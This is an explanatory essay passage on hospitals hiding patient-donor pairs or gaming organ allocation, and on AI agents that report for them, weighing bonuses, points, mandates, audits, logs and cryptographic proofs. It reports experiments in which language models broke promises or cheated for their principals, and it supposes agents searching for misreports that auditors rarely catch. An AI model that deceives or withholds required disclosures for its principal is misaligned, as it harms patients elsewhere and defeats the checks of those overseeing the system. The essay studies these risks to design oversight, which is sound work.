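Hospital A's agent can properly decline to tell a rival hospital which pairs it has. But if the clearinghouse asks the same question and the agent leaves out an easy pair, it is withholding, because the clearinghouse needs the information to compute an allocation for everyone.

The training in *Loyal Agents* doesn't teach this difference, because the agent practices only on opponents. Huang and colleagues say that legal duties to disclose come before loyalty, but they left out scenarios where the law or an institution requires disclosure, such as listing earlier visa refusals on an immigration form, and leave testing them to future work. So nobody knows whether an agent trained to keep secrets from a landlord would also keep them from a kidney exchange.

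The second half of the training, which teaches an agent to base its decisions on information its principal has authorized and to resist manipulative material from outside, could also cause problems. In earlier experiments, a short note from a clearinghouse explaining why honesty is safe reduced ranking errors. A very loyal agent might distrust such a note because it comes from outside, although the researchers didn't test this.

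There is a good case for an agent's loyalty to its principal. An agent that reveals the most its principal would pay is of little use to that principal, and principals with weak agents already lose out to those with better ones. Withholding information is also often legal, as when a telecom firm bids for fewer licenses than it wants. The agent may also not know why an asset is missing from the list. If a patient refused to share their records, an agent that overruled the hospital to be honest would expose that patient's data. And if a clearinghouse has a bad rule that penalizes full reporting, an agent that insists on candor leaves its own hospital's patients worse off.

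The first reason for candor is that when a hospital keeps its easy-to-match pairs to itself, patients elsewhere can lose more than its own patients gain. Those patients have no agent representing them in the decision and will never find out about it. A hospital that has agreed to report all its pairs also has no right to withhold any, just as taxpayers have no right to withhold income from their tax returns.

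Honesty has a stronger claim than loyalty when a hospital has accepted a duty to report and the allocation rule doesn't make its patients suffer for honesty. Unless both conditions hold, imposing a duty of honesty on agents alone would be unfair and probably ineffective, because hospitals with honest agents would lose transplants to the others and have a reason to switch agents. Under a strategyproof rule, the conflict disappears because the honest report also serves the hospital best.

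Both sides can at least agree that an agent shouldn't make false statements. Huang and colleagues treat truthfulness as a limit on loyalty, so an agent trained to their standard could leave a pair off the list but couldn't deny that the pair exists. If the form included a question about whether the list is complete, an agent that had left off a pair would have to admit it, openly refuse to answer, or lie.

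### From invented stakes to a hospital's list

People's behavior in small games can predict their behavior elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which cheating in the die-roll task correlated with fare dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. No comparable study seems to have tested whether a language model that breaks promises in a game also falsifies reports at work.

A hospital's agent may deceive less than the models in these experiments did. Bluffing is a normal part of many games, and a model that breaks an invented promise about a restaurant bill hurts nobody. The tested models cheated less for their principals when the task was about taxes instead of dice, perhaps because they recognized a real legal duty. They might be even more careful with a medical list. A hospital's instructions would probably also mention the program's rules, while the prompts in the promise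 games mentioned only the payout.

But a hospital has much more at stake than 25 cents, and it can keep rewriting its instructions or changing models until a model does what it wants. The experiments also gave each model little chance to find a justification for cheating, while a real agent could find several, such as a patient who urgently needs a kidney or a rule that everyone considers unfair.

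The statements also differ, because agents in the three games announced what they would do next, while a hospital reports which pairs it already has. Incentives affected these two kinds of statement differently in Zaman and colleagues' tests, so the rates from these games may not apply to lists of assets. *When Agents Lie* warns against using its rates as estimates for deployed systems. The same Claude model broke none of its promises in one game and 62 percent in another, so a rate from one game can be useless for predicting behavior even in another game.

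Principals were far more willing to accept cheating when they could ask for a result and leave the method to a machine. This finding is the most likely to carry over, because people will still write the instructions however much the models improve. The participants were individuals earning cents, whereas a hospital might have lawyers review its agent's instructions. Lawyers would spot an order to hide patient-donor pairs, but they could easily approve a goal of getting transplants for as many of the hospital's own patients as possible.

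## Remedies: guarantees, rewards, mandates and audits

A clearinghouse can use bonuses and points to make honest reporting more rewarding, or use mandates and audits to forbid and punish false reports. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from models and simulations.

### A bonus for easy pairs

A hospital with one easy-to-match pair (type A patient, type O donor) and two hard-to-match pairs (type O patients, type A donors) can gain by withholding the easy pair from a kidney exchange, even if the exchange guarantees it the transplants it could do alone. To remove this gain, Ashlagi and Roth designed a bonus mechanism, which they compare to a frequent flyer program.

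The clearinghouse first matches pairs that don't compete for scarce type O kidneys, such as those whose patient and donor share a blood type. A lottery then decides which hard pairs will swap with the easy ones:

1. Each hospital gets a guaranteed place for every hard pair that it could have matched internally with an easy pair.
2. The clearinghouse puts one ticket in a drum for every hard pair, including those that already have a place.
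3. It draws tickets until it has filled all the places. A hospital whose ticket comes up uses it for a hard pair that has no place yet.

The bonus is the extra ticket. A hospital that reports its easy pair gets a place for one hard pair and still has two tickets for winning a place for the other hard pair.

Suppose other hospitals have two easy pairs and four hard ones. If the hospital holds back its easy pair, six hard pairs compete for two places. If the hospital wins exactly one place, it can swap its easy pair with its remaining hard pair and get three transplants in total. If it wins neither place or both, it gets two.

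| What the hospital does | Chance of a third transplant | Expected transplants |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back the easy pair | 53% | 2.53 |
| Reports all three pairs | 60% | 2.60 |

Ashlagi and Roth prove that in a large kidney exchange pool, a hospital can gain almost nothing by hiding patient-donor pairs if the others report all of theirs. The proof assumes that hospitals aren't too big, and those with up to 30 pairs met this condition in simulations. In simulations of the mechanism with an average of ten pairs per hospital, no hospital gained by withholding pairs.

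Agarwal and colleagues object that the model is static, while real pairs arrive over time. A reward that suits a single match can differ from what a pair adds in the long run, so the mechanism could be inefficient. For example, a hospital might enter an easy pair in March and a hard pair in June. The hard pair would get no guaranteed place because the hospital never had both pairs at once, even though its easy pair helped another hospital's patient in March.

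### Points for what a pair adds

Agarwal and colleagues would instead keep an account for each hospital. A hospital earns points equal to the marginal product of each submission and spends one point whenever one of its own patients gets a transplant. The clearinghouse still looks for the best set of exchanges, but it can't let any hospital's balance fall below a set limit.

These rewards are provably the best possible from the hospitals' point of view when the pool is large enough that doubling the number of pairs doubles the number of transplants. Smaller pools require a correction to the rewards, but at the size of the National Kidney Registry the correction averages only 0.0002 of a transplant per submission.

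If the clearinghouse awarded points on submission, a hospital could collect them for pairs it never intended to match. Agarwal and colleagues would therefore award points only when the transplant takes place, and raise the award to make up for pairs that never find a match. With their estimates for patients who are not highly sensitized, the points work out as follows:

| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
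|---|---|---|
| Marginal product | 1.34 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a match | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Points earned at a match | 1.34 ÷ 0.80 = 1.68 | 0.05 ÷ 0.36 = 0.14 |
| Points spent on the hospital's own patient | 1 | 1 |
| Change in balance | +0.68 | −0.86 |

A hospital that submits two easy pairs can expect 1.6 transplants and about 1.08 spare points, enough for roughly one more transplant later. Together these are worth 2.68 transplants, compared with 2 from swapping the pairs internally. Even if the burden of submitting each pair is as bad for the hospital as losing a fifth of a transplant, submitting both is still worth 2.28.

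Better rewards would recover only some of the lost transplants, perhaps as few as 55 a year if hospitals respond weakly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also want Medicare and private insurers to help pay hospitals' costs of taking part.

The main objection is fairness. A hospital with mostly hard-to-match pairs would use up its balance, and its patients might wait longer because of the hospital's mix of patients. A looser limit on debts would protect them but also weaken the incentive to contribute easy-to-match pairs. The law may also need clarifying, although no donor receives money. The kidney exchanges that Agarwal and colleagues consulted found the idea acceptable.

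In 2015, Hajaj and colleagues proposed a credit mechanism that, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, rewards a hospital for the total number of pairs it submits, whatever their type. This is simpler because nobody has to estimate how many transplants each pair adds. But an easy pair earns the same credit as a hard one, even though the easy pair adds about 27 times as many transplants. A hospital could match two easy pairs internally, recruit two more hard pairs to submit instead, and lose no credit. The credits between countries avoid this problem when they depend on how many transplants each country adds.

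### Requiring hospitals to report

The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada require hospitals to use a single national kidney exchange program. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a mandate could recover most of the 240 to 500 transplants that the United States was losing each year. Their estimate assumes perfect enforcement and that every hospital and clearinghouse is equally good at finding matches.

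The United States could get most of this gain without merging its clearinghouses. In the simulations, a clearinghouse twice the size of the National Kidney Registry produces 0.547 transplants per donor, and one four times its size produces 0.555. With about 1,840 donors a year, the difference is only about 15 transplants. Several competing clearinghouses may also be better at coming up with new ideas, such as vouchers that give priority for a future transplant to people who donate early.

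Enforcement is harder, because a hospital could disguise an internal exchange as two ordinary donations. If the law bans internal exchanges but can't make hospitals submit their pairs, some may stop doing exchanges altogether. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital that values a transplant at $50,000 and can match 30 percent of its pairs internally, while the clearinghouse would match 50 percent.

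| Hospital's cost of submitting a pair | Transplants per 100 pairs without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 50, through the clearinghouse | 50, through the clearinghouse |
| $10,000 to $25,000 | 30, at home | 50, through the clearinghouse |
| Over $25,000 | 30, at home | 0 |

A subsidy that brought the cost below $25,000 would prevent the loss in the last row.

Ashlagi and Roth doubt that the government can compel American hospitals to share their patient-donor pairs. Many hospitals are private and independent, and lawmakers are reluctant to dictate treatment because doctors need discretion in individual cases. A hospital could also obey such a law without sharing the pairs it can match internally. It could enroll all its pairs but set the acceptable travel distance to zero for those, so that the clearinghouse could match them only with each other.

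Others are less sceptical of mandates. Mike Rees, who directs the Alliance for Paired Donation, told Ashlagi and Roth that a national system might be impossible without one. Ashlagi and Roth suggest a milder version, in which hospitals must report everything or stay out. A single exchange network could make this a condition of membership. A hospital would then join if the network guaranteed it the transplants it could do alone, but the network would still need a way to check whether members had reported everything.

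### When an audit makes lying unprofitable

Suppose a false report gains an organization G, an audit detects it with probability p, and the penalty is F. If the organization keeps what it gained, it can expect the lie to bring in

G − pF

The lie doesn't pay when pF is greater than G, that is, when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain.

In the earlier example, a hospital gained 0.4 of a transplant by keeping two easy pairs. If a transplant is worth $50,000 to the hospital, its gain G is $20,000. The penalty must then exceed $200,000 if the chance of detection is 10 percent, or $40,000 if it is 50 percent.

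A clearinghouse might prefer to deduct points instead of charging money, but with a 10 percent chance of detection, it would have to deduct more than four transplants' worth of points to deter lying. That would harm the hospital's patients, who had no part in the lie.

If the organization also loses its gain when caught, the condition becomes p(G + F) > G, which *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses in a slightly more general form. The fine in the example then need only exceed $180,000. This works for cash benefits but not for transplanted kidneys, which the authorities cannot take back.

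*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies which claims to audit when there are several levels of benefit. Suppose people can claim $100, $200 or $400, and a false claim carries a $1,000 penalty. Someone entitled to $100 gains $100 by claiming $200 and $300 by claiming $400. To make both lies unprofitable, the auditor must check just over 10 percent of the $200 claims and just over 30 percent of the $400 claims. It doesn't need to check the $100 claims, because no one can gain by falsely claiming the lowest amount.

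In this model, every audit of a false claim exposes it. That is a big assumption for kidney exchange, because an inspector who picks pairs from the clearinghouse's list can't find pairs that a hospital left off it. The inspector would need other records, such as the hospital's file of donor tests. The inspector could also check whether the hospital reported the pairs in its completed internal exchanges before matching them, but a hospital that disguised those exchanges as ordinary donations might escape this check.

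Anagnostides and colleagues write that selective verification, which means checking only some claims, can in theory be very effective even with a small number of checks. They want random audits of the devices that raise heart patients' priority, with a penalty if a board finds that a device had no clinical justification. Clinicians must already support their choice of device with physiological measurements, but Anagnostides and colleagues think the current rules leave too much room for gaming.

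But two good cardiologists may disagree about whether a patient needs a balloon pump, and a doctor who fears a penalty might withhold one from a patient who needs it. Anagnostides and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed audits could have unintended consequences.

Penalties can also punish people who meant no harm. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) looks for rules that keep people honest with as few audits as possible and without excessive penalties. It notes that some people will misreport even when honesty is best for them, because they make mistakes or don't see why the rule is safe. Language models make similar mistakes, though fewer when the interface is simpler.

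Outside theory, the fall in out-of-sequence organ placements is some evidence that oversight works, even if part of it reflects changes in coding.

A clearinghouse can also reduce the gain from lying. Under the tier system for hearts, one extra device can move a patient ahead of a large group of others. The United States ranks lung patients by a continuous score, and officials are considering the same for hearts. A continuous score removes the big jumps between tiers, but Anagnostides and colleagues point out that a doctor could still raise a patient's score with an unnecessary device.

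### When gaming moves elsewhere

Even if audits stop one kind of gaming, organizations may turn to another. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Medi-Sim, a simulated hospital in which an administrator sets the incentives and the audit rate. Care teams respond by changing how they bill, which patients they accept or delay, how hard they work and how they use scarce resources.

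One form of gaming is up-coding, or billing for a patient as if their case were more complex than it is. In a setting that gave equal weight to money and quality, Wang and colleagues raised the audit rate in steps from zero to 50 percent. The up-coding rate fell from 0.636 to 0.001, but the teams' tendency to favor simple cases over complex ones more than doubled. This made it harder for patients with complex conditions to get in, which an audit of the bills alone would not have shown.

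Bonuses for measured performance had a similar problem. The correlation between a team's score and its patients' true health was already −0.447 without bonuses, and it fell to −0.839 with the largest bonuses. The score also counted waiting times, rejections and costs, so teams could raise it without improving patients' health.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model search for better rules. Compared with a profit-seeking baseline, the best program for a mix of funds and reputation cut up-coding from 0.758 to zero, halved the rate at which teams rejected patients, and kept about 75 percent of the funds.

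The search could also edit the formula by which the simulated staff chose billing codes, and the winning program added an enormous penalty there for large exaggerations. Wang and colleagues credit this penalty with bringing up-coding to exactly zero. No regulator can rewrite the motives of real hospital staff, so the result is weak evidence about which rules would stop real up-coding.

The evidence that audits shift gaming elsewhere is stronger, because the simulated staff's formulas stayed fixed in the audit experiment. However, the staff follow those formulas instead of working out their best response, and Wang and colleagues have not fitted the numbers to any real hospital. They also checked the simulator against known patterns in health care, including this effect of audits, so its agreement with those patterns is not independent evidence.

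The same could happen with donor hearts. If audits made it risky for a transplant center to use an unnecessary balloon pump, the center could list patients early instead. Device auditors should therefore also check how ill patients are when they join the list.

### Cheaper lies and cheaper checks

An AI agent can make it much easier to find a profitable misreport. If the clearinghouse publishes its matching rule, an agent could simulate the match on thousands of possible lists and learn from past audits which entries inspectors rarely check. Even the small gain that the bonus mechanism leaves might then be worth looking for.

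A clearinghouse should therefore not count on participants to overlook a lie that would benefit them, or to choose honesty when lying would serve them equally well. Das and colleagues design their audits on the assumption that, if several patterns of reporting are stable, participants will settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

AI also makes checking cheaper. A program could compare every report with the hospital's records, while a human team might check one in ten. In the example of the two easy pairs, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent cuts the necessary penalty by four fifths. Das and colleagues prove that cheaper audits can only help the auditor in their model.

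However, a program that checks everyone can also wrongly accuse many innocent people. Das and colleagues mention the fear that AI will cut thousands of eligible people off from benefits by flagging them for fraud. They suggest that AI could instead select a limited number of cases for humans to audit. This division of work seems sensible for hospitals too, since an unusual list of pairs often has an innocent explanation.

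Logs may be the biggest advantage that AI agents give an inspector. A transplant coordinator who withholds a pair from the exchange may leave no record of the reason. With an AI agent, a hospital can store the agent's instructions, the files it read and the report it sent. An inspector could then see that the hospital had told the agent to leave out easy-to-match pairs, or that the agent had read files on ten pairs and reported eight.

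But the log begins when the agent gets the file, so it doesn't show which pairs the staff removed beforehand. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* goes beyond logging by having language-model agents submit their reasoning in a form that others can check. The receiver rejects proposals it can't verify. In the paper's model, occasional checks can then be enough to discourage misreporting.

### Proofs about rules and inputs

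A participant may also want proof that the clearinghouse followed its own rule. Some processors have a protected area where a program can run without interference from the computer's owner. In a process called attestation, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs a statement containing it. Anyone who knows the right fingerprint can then check which program ran.

With this method, an ad exchange could prove that it had run an ordinary second-price auction on the bids it received. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system in which a public program handles all of a private agent's inputs and outputs, and the signed statement shows that the agent's answer passed through that program. A hospital could use the method this way to keep its agent secret and still prove that the public program had forwarded every pair in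 its file.

Attestation is less useful if the rule is secret, because outsiders can't learn what the code does from its fingerprint. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a solution in which someone audits the code privately and ties the findings to the code's fingerprint. Outsiders can then confirm that the audited code is the code that ran. This might suit a company like Google, which doesn't have to publish the code that picks the winning ad.

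A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, as *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) explains. A hospital could prove that the test results in its file meet the program's requirements without showing anyone the file. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that proving what a large language model did this way still takes far too much computation. For now, a hospital with a language-model agent would have to use trusted hardware.

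Neither kind of proof shows that the inputs were true. Suppose a hospital has ten pairs, deletes the two easy ones from its file and gives the other eight to its agent, which reports them all. The hospital can then give a valid proof that its agent reported every pair in the file, even though the hospital hid two pairs before the program started.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) calls this problem the source-integrity gap. In its system, an agent can't produce a valid proof of a false statement or reuse an old proof for a new request. But the statement is about the data the agent received, so a valid proof doesn't show that the data is accurate. The paper leaves for future work a secure way to bring data into the protected hardware.

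In kidney exchange, an independent laboratory could sign each donor's test results and send the clearinghouse a count of the donors tested. A hospital that wanted to hide a patient-donor pair would then also have to hide it from the laboratory, which is easy only if the hospital does its own testing. Signatures would help less with donor hearts, because they could prove that a patient has a balloon pump but not that the patient needed one.

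Proofs are better at stopping invented assets than hidden ones. A clearinghouse can reject a pair that lacks signed test results, but this check can't catch a pair that a hospital never submits. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyzes the case where agents can underreport but not overreport. The clearinghouse then only has to remove the incentive to underreport, which gives it more freedom in setting rewards. Points based on marginal product work well here because a hospital that hides an easy-to-match pair loses the points that pair would have earned.
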